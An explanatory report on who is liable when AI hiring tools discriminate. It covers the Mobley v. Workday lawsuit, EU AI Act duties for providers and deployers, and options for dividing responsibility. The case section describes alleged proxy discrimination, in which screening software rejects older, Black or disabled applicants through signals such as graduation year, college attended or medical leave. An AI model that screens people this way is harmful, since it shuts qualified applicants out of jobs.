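Derek Mobley is a black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software to collect and screen applications, and that he was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He complained to the EEOC in 2021, and sued Workday in February 2023 after the agency dismissed his complaint, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

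The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. According to Law and the Workplace (2024), one problem was that he had not made clear whose use of the tools was discriminatory.

Mobley did better on his second attempt, when he argued that Workday was an agent of the employers. The law's definition of "employer" includes agents. Judge Rita Lin accepted in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, its customers had delegated to its software the job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

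Workday replied that it only sold software. At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly removes every applicant who attended a historically black college. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't have intended the discrimination. If the vendor isn't liable for intentional discrimination, it seems nobody is.

Lin also explained that the maker of a spreadsheet program is not liable as an employer's agent if the employer uses the program to sort people by birth date and remove everyone over 40, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

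A chatbot can fall on either side of that line. It does roughly what the spreadsheet did when it keeps only people who graduated since 2024, but it takes part in the decision when it judges who will fit in. The agency theory also fits a firm that sells a hiring assistant better than it fits the developer of a general-purpose model. An employer whose recruiter pastes CVs into a free chatbot may not have delegated anything to the chatbot's developer, which never offered to screen applicants.

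In the same order, Lin dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because awareness of a disparity does not amount to intent. But she let his disparate-impact claims go ahead and accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred his race and age from two proxies on his CV, a degree from Morehouse College and the graduation year 1995.

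In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rests mainly on Mobley's allegations and lets Workday challenge the group later with evidence. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* summarises Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026, made after three more plaintiffs had joined the case. She refused to dismiss the claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable under that law only if its customers were, since agents are liable for their own conduct under a 2023 decision of California's Supreme Court.

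One plaintiff's disability claim also survived. She alleges that the software can use medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment as proxies for poor health. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.

In July Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two appeals courts elsewhere have held that applicants can't, so the age claim could still fail on appeal.

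Workday denies wrongdoing. It told Sellers (2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*) that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously. A system that looks only at qualifications could still discriminate by proxy.

The plaintiffs can't see the results of those tests. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that lawyer-client confidentiality protects the results, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

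Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the latest step, a pair of filings from 10 November in which Workday asks the court to break up the age group and reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it.

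Workday also says that in their declarations the plaintiffs report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of all applicants would be, because it covers only people who joined a lawsuit over their rejections. Most of them would report being turned down whether or not the feature was on.

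Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years into the case, no court has found that Workday's software disadvantaged anyone. The rulings so far concern which allegations would break the law if true.

### What the EU requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance instead of leaving courts to work out who was responsible. It classes AI systems used for recruitment, and for some credit and insurance decisions, as high-risk. The *provider* of such a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A firm that sells a hiring assistant is therefore its provider, even if another company built the underlying model.

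The provider must assess the risks of the system's intended use and of any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It must also check its data for bias, build in automatic logging and supply instructions. The deployer must follow those instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, tell applicants that the system is being used, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Under the Act, an employer that turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking applicants can also become a provider and take on the heavier duties. It is less clear whether one recruiter using a free chatbot can have the same effect.

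None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay was partly meant to let companies receive technical standards and guidelines before the duties apply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

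The amendments also extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help auditors who lack data on race and similar characteristics. Until the new dates arrive, a rejected applicant in the EU has to rely mainly on discrimination and data protection law.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

Lawmakers could hold only the user responsible, divide responsibility according to what each party controls, or make the developer answer for any misuse it could foresee. The table compares how well each approach would work against proxy discrimination.

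| Who is responsible | Who could prevent a proxy | Who could prove one |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | The user, if she recognises it | Often nobody, because no company has to keep records |
| Each party for what it controls | The user, the employer and the companies behind the tool, each for its own part | The employer, from its prompts and applications, and the software firm, from its tests |
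| The developer, for foreseeable misuse | The developer in obvious cases, but not where the answer depends on the job | The developer may have the prompts, but seldom knows who got the job |

Holding only the user responsible makes some sense when she chose a proxy on purpose, since nobody else knew her reason. It doesn't work when the model introduced the bias, because she could neither see nor remove it. It would also give her employer a reason to delete the prompts, since keeping them could only cause trouble for its staff.

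Developers, unlike employers, can change a model for every customer at once, so it is reasonable to expect them to deal with explicit exclusions and with age ranges that nobody asked for. Foreseeable misuse is a much wider category, though. A developer liable for the payroll manager's postcode request would probably also block the identical request for gas engineers.

Dividing responsibility is the best of the three options, because it can put each duty on a party able to carry it out. But each party may refer the applicant to another, as some of Workday's customers did when the plaintiffs asked for data. To avoid this, the employer or landlord should be responsible to the applicant for the whole decision, and then recover its losses from the software firm or developer if their product caused the problem.

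The law would also have to specify who must keep the prompts and the rejected applications, and what happens if these records are missing. Courts could extend the *Danfoss* rule on opaque pay systems so that an employer that deleted its recruiters' prompts would have to prove that it did not discriminate.
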